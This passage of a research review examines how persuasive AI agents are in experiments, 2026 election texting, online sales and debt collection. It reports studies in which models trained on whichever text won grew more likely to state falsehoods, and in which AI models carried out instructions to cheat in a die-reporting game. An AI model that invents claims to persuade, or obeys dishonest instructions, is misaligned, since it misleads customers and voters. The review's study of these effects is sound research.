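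The most striking gain comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. According to Dalmiere and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. Both figures describe the same result, because if the odds start at 1 to 1, an 81.2% increase makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a 64.4% chance.

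That comparison changes two things at once, since one debater is an AI with personal information and the other is a human without it. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4 being a better debater. Measuring the effect of personalisation alone requires comparing the same AI with and without the information.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of using GPT-4 to argue against people's existing views. Its two experiments, run in May 2024, covered immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and schools, with 1,819. GPT-4 wrote a generic message, wrote a message tailored to the participant, argued directly in a six-turn conversation, or used a six-turn conversation to interview participants about their own reasons for changing their minds. All four moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message had no clear advantage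 over the generic one.

The experiments could detect a difference of 2 points, so a big benefit from personalisation is unlikely, but they could have missed a smaller one. Hackenburg and colleagues had many more participants and could detect much smaller differences. They tried three ways of personalising, including adding the person's own explanation of their view to the AI's instructions and training the reward model on demographic data. The average gain was 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method gained more than 1 point. That fits Argyle and colleagues' result, but it is harder to reconcile with a large gain in the GPT-4 debates, unless much of that gain came from GPT-4 itself rather than the personal data.

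The two teams' results differ on whether conversation persuades more than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found that six turns of dialogue persuaded people little more than one message did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, a written message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation with it by 10.5. The AI may have packed more claims into those conversations, but neither team tested this explanation.

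If conversation does help, it may also explain why personal data adds so little. Even without a profile, an AI agent can respond to the objection a person has just written, so knowing that they are 54 and voted Conservative may not help much more.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, caution against reading too much into such results. They had found no benefit from tailoring political messages to people's demographic characteristics, but still expected other methods and better models to find one. In a close election, even half a point could matter to a campaign that reached enough voters. Still, the number of claims an AI system makes and whether they are true are probably greater concerns than how much personal information it has about the people it is trying to persuade.

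### Agreeing is different from acting

Most of this evidence concerns opinions, but campaigns and charities want people to act, by voting or donating. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 people that used eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign on a separate website with their name and email address, and only completed signatures counted. Those who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

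The instruction to provide facts about the issue did not have the same advantage in getting people to sign. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about 12 points with it and 13 without it. In the second, it ranked last of eight strategies, raising signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and starting with a small request before making a larger one raised it by 20.6. Letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

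The researchers found almost no relationship between effects on attitudes and effects on signing across all the versions of the AI they tried. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 in the second. With so few versions, the true correlation in the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 by a standard calculation, and the second is even less certain. All eight strategies also worked fairly well for signing, so there was little variation for a correlation to detect. A deployer therefore can't assume that the AI that changes the most minds will also produce the most action, but these results are too uncertain to show that the two are unrelated.

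Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. An agent that collects signatures may therefore be prompting people to act on views they already held, which is easier than changing their minds and seems less objectionable.

This is partly good for honesty, because a charity that wants donations from existing supporters has less to gain from filling a conversation with claims, and so may face less of a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. But the strategies in the petition study also included stirring up emotion and getting people to imagine how much they would regret not signing. An agent can use either strategy without saying anything false, so a fact-checker would not flag it.

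### Rewarding whatever wins

So far, the AI's inaccuracy has been a side effect of the instructions and training researchers chose. A system that learns from its own results can also become less honest without anyone choosing a strategy.

Suppose a shop's AI drafts two sales pitches for each of 10,000 products and keeps whichever one customers prefer. At first, 2% of drafts contain an invented feature, and such a draft beats an honest one 60% of the time because the invented feature sounds useful. In 392 pairs, exactly one draft will contain an invention, and it will win in 235 of them. In 4 more pairs, both drafts will contain one. This leaves 239 winners with an invented feature, or 2.4%. If the shop trains the AI to imitate the winners, the AI will invent features slightly more often, and another round would bring the share to about 2.9%. This can happen without anyone at the shop asking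 for it or reading a false pitch.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran an experiment along these lines with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, then played an audience of 20 people, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

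The researchers then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In one variant, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They tested each trained model head-to-head against its original version on 1,024 new items and used GPT-4o to check the texts for problems. The table gives the results for the variant with comments.

| Task | Model | Wins against its original self | Texts with false content before training | After training |
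|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The trained models won more often in every case, and in five of the six they also wrote more falsehoods. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. These problems appeared even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to be truthful and keep to the facts they had.

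Some of the headline figures sound more dramatic than the results behind them. El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The "sales" figure means that the model won 56.3% of choices between two pitches, and nothing was actually sold. The share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. The two headline figures also come from different versions of the training. One version gained 6.3 points and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the other gained 5.9 points and raised it by 14.0%.

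Other results don't fit a simple tradeoff between winning and honesty. After training, Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly won more often, while Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often. The clearest drop in accuracy was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with false content nearly tripled. One post inflated the death toll reported in an article.

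### What simulated audiences can't tell us

El and Zou tested only one set of results on people. They showed participants two product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from its trained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The trained version won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate predicted using simulated customers. For sales pitches, the simulated audience seems to be a reasonable guide to which text people prefer at first sight. El and Zou did not run a similar test for campaign statements or social media posts.

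The test also does not show whether people preferred the false pitches. GPT-4o mini may have favoured some invented details that real customers would have ignored or found suspicious. If so, training on real customers would have produced fewer such details.

More importantly, a simulated customer never receives the product, so it can't discover that the headphones aren't waterproof, return them, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. A shop that trained its agent on sales minus refunds would penalize at least some false pitches. A shop that trained it on clicks, as Meta trained AdLlama, would record the reward before the customer could discover that a claim was false. How much deception a system learns may therefore depend heavily on how long the deployer keeps tracking outcomes. Elections are a harder case, because voters can't take back their votes and may never find out that a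 claim was false.

Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model partly fills this gap, because it was trained on real people's changes of opinion. It also made the open models more persuasive and less accurate. The 2.2-point loss of accuracy was modest, but in the same direction as in most of El and Zou's simulations. The reward model was trained only on what people believed right after a conversation, so, like the simulated customer, it doesn't account for anything that happens later.

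Many deployers never train a model. They rent a commercial one and write instructions for it. But they can produce the same effect as training if they try several sets of instructions and keep the one that raises the most money. Unless someone checks the transcripts for accuracy, they may not know why that set works.

### Setting a goal without saying how

In these cases, nobody wants the system to deceive, but other people might not mind if it did, as long as they don't have to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and reported the results, earning one US cent per point. Anyone could cheat by reporting a six every time.

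When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reports to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

| How people instructed the machine | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

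To cheat with rules, participants had to write down that a two should become a six, whereas with the dial they only had to turn it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that vagueness makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can get the benefit without spelling out the dishonest act, even to themselves. The figures were nearly identical in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

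The 15% includes only people who chose the extreme "maximize accuracy" setting; anyone who chose one of the five middle positions counted as a partial cheat. In this game, the machine could also raise profits only by misreporting. A sales manager who tells an agent to increase revenue has not asked it to lie, since the agent could find customers who need the product. The experiment shows that people request dishonesty more readily when they don't have to describe it, but it doesn't show that 85% of managers would request it.

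Organisations usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions are more reassuring. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the same game, to be carried out by a human or a machine. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, roughly as many as with written rules, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people. Having to put a request into words seems to restrain people somewhat, whether a human or a machine will receive it.

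When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though they earned money for complying. The AI models overwhelmingly did as they were told. Developers have since replaced all the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so current models may refuse more often. Still, an organisation that replaces its canvassers with software loses people who might have refused dishonest instructions.

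Köbis and colleagues also tried adding prohibitions. These reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective was a forceful ban on the specific kind of cheating, placed in the user's own message. A campaign could similarly forbid its agent to mention any endorsement that is not in the approved documents. But the campaign would have to anticipate that the agent might invent endorsements, along with every other false claim that might win over a voter.

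## Does it work on voters outside the experiment?

Vendors and campaigns have disclosed how many voters replied to their AI agents in 2026, but nobody appears to have published a randomised trial testing whether those conversations changed any votes. Without a trial, one can estimate the number of votes changed by multiplying the number of people a campaign texted by the share who talked with the agent and by the likely effect of a conversation. For a single congressional campaign, the estimate may be only a handful of votes.

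### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

It is hard to say how many campaigns used agents because many clients don't want to go public. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told KERA News that candidates want to protect their "secret sauce", and said he doesn't know how the public will feel about the tool. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. It had reached about half that target when its chief executive spoke to KERA. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News before the election that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage".

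AI is much more common in campaigns' internal work. In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), a poll of American political consultants, 76% said AI had played a significant or moderate role in campaigns over the past year, up from 52% in 2025. Most still used it for internal tasks. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) suggests one reason: using AI for back-office work lets a candidate benefit from it without angering voters who dislike it.

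Three organisations have given figures for how many people talked with their agents. All three had an interest in the agents looking successful.

| Source of the figures | Texts | Conversations | Conversations per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political (vendor), all its campaigns | 3 million | 35,000 | 1.2 |
| Defend Our Courts (deployer), Wisconsin | 1.1 million | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| Ace Parsi's campaign (deployer), West Virginia | 23,000 | 400 | 1.7 |

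Santalucia also told KERA News that 5–10% of people respond, but in the same interview he counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%. Both figures could be right if most replies are "STOP" or an insult and never become a conversation, or if Vector texted many people more than once.

It's also unclear what counts as a conversation. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that "over 10,000 responded" in Wisconsin, while Deseret News reported more than 10,000 "conversations" there. Someone who texts back "who is this?" has responded, but has not had the kind of discussion that changed minds in experiments.

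Santalucia told CBS News that 10–20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, and told KERA that the same proportion exchange ten or more texts. The number of texts is probably the better measure of engagement, since an hour of texting can include long gaps.

Chris Taylor, the candidate Defend Our Courts supported, won easily. She would almost certainly have won without the agent, so her victory is not evidence that it worked.

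Since the November election, reporting on AI's influence has been about advertisements. According to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), campaigns and outside groups spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans. Many of those candidates lost, and analysts thought the ads had made little difference. But candidates lose for many reasons, and an obviously fake video is quite different from an agent that answers questions. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Texas, said he takes an AI ad as a sign that the people behind it don't care about their work, a complaint that might also apply to agents.

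### India and other uses of automated conversation

Indian parties tried similar tools earlier, in the 2024 general election. They hired technologists to build bots that talked with voters about policy, New Lines reports. An analysis published by DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, found 62 AI-related cases in 1,536 news articles from the first half of that year, and describes parties sending voters personalised WhatsApp messages. Digital Narratives reports that AI-generated phone calls "flooded the campaign space", and that people in the industry expected the calls to cut costs by a factor of up to 50.

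According to Indiastat, by the Indian state elections of April and May 2026, a campaign could produce personalised audio and video in dozens of languages within minutes. Much of this is closer to broadcasting than to conversation. The tools spread quickly in a country with many languages and very large electorates, but we can't tell from this whether they won votes.

### From texts to votes

A rough estimate for any texting campaign needs four numbers:

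votes changed = people texted × share who talk × votes changed per conversation × share of the effect left on election day

Parsi's campaign supplies the first two. It sent 23,000 texts, and 1.7% of recipients talked with the agent, which makes about 400 conversations.

Nobody knows the third number, so suppose that 100 conversations change 4 votes. In the experiment with American presidential candidates, the more successful chatbot moved opponents by nearly 4 points, but those were points on a rating scale. Someone can go from 20 to 24 out of 100 and still vote for the other candidate. The assumption gives:

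400 × 0.04 = 16 votes

Some of this will fade before election day. About a third of the effect in that experiment remained after a month, which would leave Parsi with 5 votes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline on immigration in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A chatbot raised the share of people who supported a policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. On an average of three related questions, 57% of the original change remained. At these rates, Parsi would be left with 6 or 9 votes.

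Under the same assumptions, Vector would have changed 1,400 votes across all its campaigns before decay, and about 470 after a month. Defend Our Courts would have changed 400 votes before decay, and less of that effect would have had time to fade because it held its conversations in the last three weeks.

The estimate of four votes per 100 conversations may be too high, because some people who reply already support the candidate and none are paid to stay and listen. It may also be too low, since chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Even 10 changed votes per 100 conversations would give Parsi only 40 votes, before accounting for the effect fading over time.

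The formula also leaves out the 22,600 people who got a text and never talked with the agent. If the text lost Parsi the vote of one in 1,400 of them, it would cancel out all 16 votes. This is plausible because many people dislike these messages. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told KERA News that they make her "super, super annoyed". An unanswered text could also help a candidate, for instance by reminding a supporter to vote. The campaign can't tell from its transcripts which happens more often, because these people don't appear in them.

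### Why reach may matter more than skill

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive a message is, when the number of people it reaches matters more. A message's total effect depends on both, but widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even ten times more persuasive than an average one. An ordinary message will therefore usually have a greater total effect than a very persuasive one if many more people see it.

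In Parsi's campaign, an agent twice as persuasive would change 32 votes instead of 16. Doubling persuasiveness would be hard to achieve, since the AI systems that beat champion debaters were only about 1.6 times as persuasive. If ten times as many people talked with the original agent, it would change 160 votes.

There is a limit to how many votes a group can change by sending more texts. To change 5,000 votes in Wisconsin at a rate of 4 per 100 conversations, a group would need 125,000 conversations. At the response rate Defend Our Courts reported, that would take nearly 14 million texts, more than two for every resident of the state. The group could text the same voters repeatedly, but people who ignored the first message are probably less likely to answer later ones.

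A better language model does little about this, because people decide whether to reply before the agent has had a chance to persuade them. In 2024, Peter Dixon, a candidate for Congress in California, used an AI phone-banker from Civox. A reporter found it surprisingly good at handling interruptions and trick questions. But Jim Ross, a veteran political consultant, doubted it would help. He said the hard part is getting voters to answer the phone at all, according to The San Francisco Standard's *This Silicon Valley candidate is using freakishly smart AI bots to call voters*. Texts can also go unseen, because Apple now filters some of them out of the main inbox, as Campaigns & Elections notes.

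The exposure argument is weaker when the two kinds of exposure differ a lot. Someone who texts with an agent for an hour hears far more of the campaign's case than someone who half-watches an advertisement, though both count as "exposed". A campaign choosing between ads and an agent therefore needs to know the cost of each per person persuaded.

People also seek out chatbots on their own. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10–15% of Americans said they use chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude to learn about elections, roughly ten times the share who talk with a campaign's agent. But these chatbots don't represent a campaign, and ChatGPT rarely recommends a candidate. Princeton researchers had people in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT whom to vote for, given the issue they cared about most. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT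 will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that it named a better match in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 afterwards.

### What does a persuaded voter cost?

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of persuading voters with a chatbot, including the cost of getting them to talk to it. They recruited people through a Meta ad that invited them to chat, a similar ad that offered them $1, and Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. For comparison, they used YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

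For the unpaid Meta ad, they spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the language model cost another 5 cents. They assumed that each conversation would have the same effect as in their experiment, where support was 5 percentage points higher about a month later. It would therefore take 20 conversations to persuade one person:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter

| Method | Cost | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
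|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, unpaid chat | $3.68 per conversation | 5 | $74 |
| Meta ad, $1 for chatting | $2.64 per conversation | 5 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 per conversation | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube ad | $50 per 1,000 views | 0.05 | $100 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who has come to support lower college fees for illegal immigrants, not necessarily someone who has changed their vote. The estimates also include anyone who sent the chatbot at least one message. Including only people who sent at least two raises the $53 estimate to about $73.

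The chatbot's apparent cost advantage over advertising depends heavily on the last row of the table. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an ad's effect in an experiment would survive in the real world, where viewers pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the ads and 100% for the chatbot. Using 14% for the ads lowers their cost per persuaded voter from $100 to about $7, far below the chatbot's cost even if the chatbot keeps its full effect.

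There is a case for the lower figure, because field experiments often find that campaigning has very little effect and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. But similar doubts apply to the chatbot. Applying the same 14% to it would raise its cost to roughly $340–$530. For the chatbot, 14% is probably too low, since someone typing replies is at least paying attention, but 100% is surely too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, and found that Prolific participants differed from people recruited on Meta in ways that could make the chatbot seem more persuasive than it is. Their estimates therefore give a campaign little reason to think an agent would be cheaper than advertising.

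In a later experiment with newer models, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than a short video on the same immigration policy. If that advantage lasted, the chatbot's cost would fall to roughly $32–$49, still well above $7.

Ads are also easier to scale up than chatbot conversations. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign whose chatbot talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad that offered $1, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. That is about the same rate as for campaign texts, despite the offer of money. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000 of them, even if the ads kept only 1% of their effect.

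### Why a campaign might use an agent anyway

Further drops in the cost of running AI systems would hardly change Chen and colleagues' estimates, because the language model accounted for only 5 cents of the $3.68. Nearly all the rest went to finding someone willing to talk.

The savings are much larger for a campaign that would otherwise need people to hold the conversations. Civox's chief executive told The San Francisco Standard that an AI robocall costs 5–15 cents, compared with $1.25–$1.50 for each call a human canvasser dials. If Vector's 35,000 conversations had taken a volunteer 15 minutes each, they would have required 8,750 hours. A well-funded Senate campaign might find enough people to do this, but a long-shot House candidate probably couldn't. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper that has not been peer-reviewed, similarly predicts that AI will help groups with few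 resources the most, but that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale.

If Defend Our Courts did change 400 votes, they made no difference to Taylor's easy win but could have decided a race with a margin of 300. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. However, a campaign rarely knows beforehand that its race will be that close, and it could spend the same money on other ways of winning 400 votes.

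An agent could help a campaign even if it changed no votes. Tom Carroll of Convos told Deseret News that his company can tell campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. A candidate who learns that people are worried about a hospital closure can then address it in every speech. The people who talk with an agent are unlikely to be typical, though. Parsi's campaign heard from 400 people, about as many as in a small poll, but they were the 1.7% who chose to talk with a chatbot. Their conversations can reveal a concern the campaign had missed, but they are a poor guide to how many voters share it.

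Agents might also get supporters to vote, which is easier than converting opponents. In the petition experiments, signing rose mainly among people who already agreed with the cause. Jessica Alter, whose group Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that texts can still raise turnout and that AI might help. She was less keen on using it to "rescue channels that people already hate".

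Research on automated phone calls gives mixed support for this hope. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* describes a randomised trial in which calls costing about 5 cents each raised neither turnout nor support for a candidate. In *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls*, Kling and Stratmann (2022) found that calls increased turnout in a large field experiment, but they note that most published research finds little or no effect. Those calls played a recording, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI agent could do.

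### How to find out

Messages that work in survey experiments may not work during an election. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust in elections* reports on a field experiment with a campaign to reassure conservative voters in Texas during the 2024 election. Similar messages had worked well in survey experiments, but the campaign raised neither general confidence in elections nor turnout.

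In the closest study, Stanford Impact Labs tested a nonpartisan AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used it reported a greater increase in their intention to vote than those who used their preferred source of election information. Some may not have gone on to vote, and the guide was not meant to win votes for anyone.

During the 2018 midterms, researchers ran the right kind of trial with ordinary campaign texts, a national field experiment that measured their effect on turnout (Northeastern Global News, 2026). Public records in the United States show whether someone voted, so researchers can check turnout without asking people. The choice of candidate is secret, so they would have to ask people about it afterwards.

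The simplest way to test an agent would be to have it text a random half of a list, then compare how the two halves voted. The comparison would include people who never reply, so it would reflect any annoyance the texts cause. But 16 votes among 23,000 people is an average effect of 0.07 percentage points. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 8 million people in each group, and would have to know how all of them voted, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

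A more practical trial would begin when someone replies. Software would randomly assign that person to the agent or to a short scripted answer, and researchers would compare the two groups after the election. If the agent changed 4 votes per 100 conversations, about 2,500 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect, provided they said how they had voted. Vector's 35,000 conversations would have supplied several times as many people as needed. This design would not measure the effect on people who never reply, but it would test the claim vendors make for their agents.

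## Does it work on customers and borrowers?

Shops and lenders can test AI agents more easily than campaigns can, because their own records show who bought and who repaid. The results vary widely. A chatbot raised sales by 16.3% on one shopping platform, while a Chinese lender's AI callers recovered much less money than its human callers. Much of the difference comes from what the AI replaced and what it asked people to do.

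### A chatbot in place of no answer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The researchers had sales records for five.

| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic message that nobody was available | +16.3% |
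| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation of the query | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | The existing description, if there was one | +2.1% |
| Writing phone notifications | Mostly standard messages by staff | +1.6% (could be chance) |
| Rewriting titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (could be chance) |

The platform's own analysts evaluated the other two and reported that AI raised the success rate in disputes over reversed payments by 15%, and that live translation raised satisfaction with customer service by 5.2%. They did not say whether chance could explain either result.

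The chatbot experiment involved 44,614 people who had asked a question about one of the platform's own products. About 6 in 100 bought something after getting the automatic message, compared with 7.3 in 100 after talking to the chatbot. Buyers did not spend significantly more each, so the gain came from more people buying.

Some customers may have left because the automatic message annoyed them, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human staff and found that its service was of similar quality. When the chatbot could pass customers on to a person, they spent 11.5% more than customers who dealt only with staff. For a shop that already answers customers' questions, this figure is a better guide than 16.3%, but it is less certain (p < 0.1) and applies to a chatbot working alongside people.

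AI-written product descriptions also seem to have helped most where customers had little or no information. They raised sales by 6.5% for products that previously had fewer than 50 words of description, and had no significant effect for products that had more. Two of the five researchers consulted for the platform during the project and a third was its employee, although the platform gave them detailed data and they also report the uses that failed.

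### Borrowers who owe money

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines payments that fell overdue in 2021 and 2022 at a Chinese online lender that has used AI callers since 2018. The AI spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted each answer into one of seven categories, such as "can't pay" or "already paid", and replied from a script. If a borrower yelled, it gave a general reply and ended the call. An agent built on a current language model would be far more flexible.

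The researchers compared AI and human callers in two ways. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently, and gave larger ones to people by the sixth day. Borrowers just below and just above the 300-yuan line were otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in repayment at that line is probably due to the callers. The second comparison used a randomised experiment that the lender ran on larger debts. People called half the borrowers from the start, while the AI called the other half on days 2 to 5 and people took over on day 6.

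Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid, discounting later payments by 24% a year. The table gives the AI group's shortfall in percentage points.

| Days after the due date | AI throughout, small debts | AI for four days, then people, larger debts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

The early figures for small debts understate the AI's disadvantage, because until day 6 the AI also called most of the borrowers just above the cutoff. In the randomised experiment, the repayment gap peaked at 12 points on day 5, when the AI group had repaid about a quarter less than the other group.

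Human callers then closed most of the gap within days, but never all of it. A shortfall of 0.7 points is only 7 yuan for every 1,000 overdue. However, borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers called only by people, 60% missed the next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 points higher in the AI group. For the twelfth payment, the difference was still 1.3 points.

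Choi and colleagues suspect that the lasting harm is specific to contact from an AI, because weak starts by human callers had only brief effects. Borrowers whom people first called at a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day, and those who got an inexperienced caller repaid 1.1 points less, but both differences soon disappeared. These setbacks were much smaller than the AI's 9 points, though, and the researchers acknowledge that a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting harm.

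### Promises that don't feel binding

Both AI and human callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered on day 2 and found that the AI got a promise 21 percentage points less often. Borrowers who promised the AI were also 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who promised a person. For the AI, only promises to pay that same day counted, whereas for human callers, promises to pay the next day counted too, so the comparison of payment rates should have favoured the AI.

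The researchers' explanation is that people dislike breaking a promise but may not feel they owe a machine anything. It may also be less embarrassing to let a machine down. Consistent with this, borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who talked to a person and made none. Among borrowers who talked to the AI, the difference was 13 points.

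This is suggestive, but borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who promised a machine may have differed from those who promised a person. The AI was also worse at conversation. Its calls averaged 28 seconds, 19 seconds shorter than the human ones. A borrower who spent longer working out with a caller where the money would come from may simply have made a more realistic promise.

Human callers also made 29% more calls per borrower on day 2. The AI trailed them by 8.8 points that day, and Choi and colleagues estimate that its longer wait between calls explains only 1.7 of those points.

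Human callers also phoned the parents or colleagues whom borrowers had listed as emergency contacts more often than the AI did. In April 2022, the lender stopped all calls to these contacts before day 5. The AI's shortfall through day 4 then fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Some of the human advantage therefore probably came from pressure through family and workplace, but most of it did not.

Subtracting the human callers' salaries reduces their advantage. The researchers could then no longer detect a difference for small debts after about eight months. For larger debts, weighted by their size, the AI still brought in slightly less. This calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers and of developing the software.

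### Would a better AI close the gap?

The lender upgraded its AI five times during the study. The upgrade with the clearest benefit raised repayments over the first five days by 3 points, but human callers then collected about 2 points less on day 6, because the easier borrowers had already paid. That upgrade made no detectable difference to the damage a year later.

Those upgrades mostly improved speech recognition, so they are weak evidence of how a modern language model would do. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested 16 language models on a debt-collection benchmark, not on real borrowers, and found that most struggled. If the main problem is that people don't feel bound by a promise to a machine, even a fluent machine may not solve it unless people mistake it for a person. Choi and colleagues also suggest that once people can't tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume every caller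 is an AI and cooperate less with all of them.

How well AI persuades also depends on what it asks people to do. Choi and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, in which AI callers sold an attractive loan renewal as well as proficient staff did, as long as the AI didn't disclose what it was at the start of the call. A shopper who asks about a product probably wants to buy something, and a borrower who accepts a good offer gains from it, but repaying an old debt is much less appealing. AI was better than professional canvassers at raising charity donations, but those donors were giving away money that researchers had just given them.

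### A vendor tests its own agent

A more recent trial ran from May to September 2026 with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, which sold products such as furniture, cosmetics and hotel rooms. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that a sales agent called Javo did as well as human chat staff at 1.8% of the cost per conversation. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo. He does not claim that anyone outside the company reviewed the statistics, and no one appears to have checked the results independently. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) also studies AI selling, but it draws on the same collection of conversations as Javo's training data and does not retest Javo.

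The company trained Javo from an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training rewarded replies that came before a customer moved closer to buying. In El and Zou's simulations, a similar kind of reward tended to make models less accurate. Tannenbaum's team therefore added 34,000 examples that taught the agent not to invent discounts or product claims. On a test with simulated customers, a version without those examples scored 7.13 out of 10 for selling and the finished agent scored 7.01, a difference too small to show that the examples made Javo worse at selling.

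Software randomly showed visitors a version of a site with no agent, with Javo, or with a rival agent built on GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the usual human chat staff instead. Of the people who wrote to Javo on those sites during staffed hours, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to staff. The data are compatible with Javo's rate being anywhere from 5% lower to 6% higher than the staff's, in relative terms. Customers rated the two almost identically, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5.

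A conversation with Javo cost 6 cents and one with staff cost $3.40, but the 6 cents covers only running and monitoring the model, not any fee a shop would pay the vendor. The 59 staff were ordinary chat workers rather than top salespeople.

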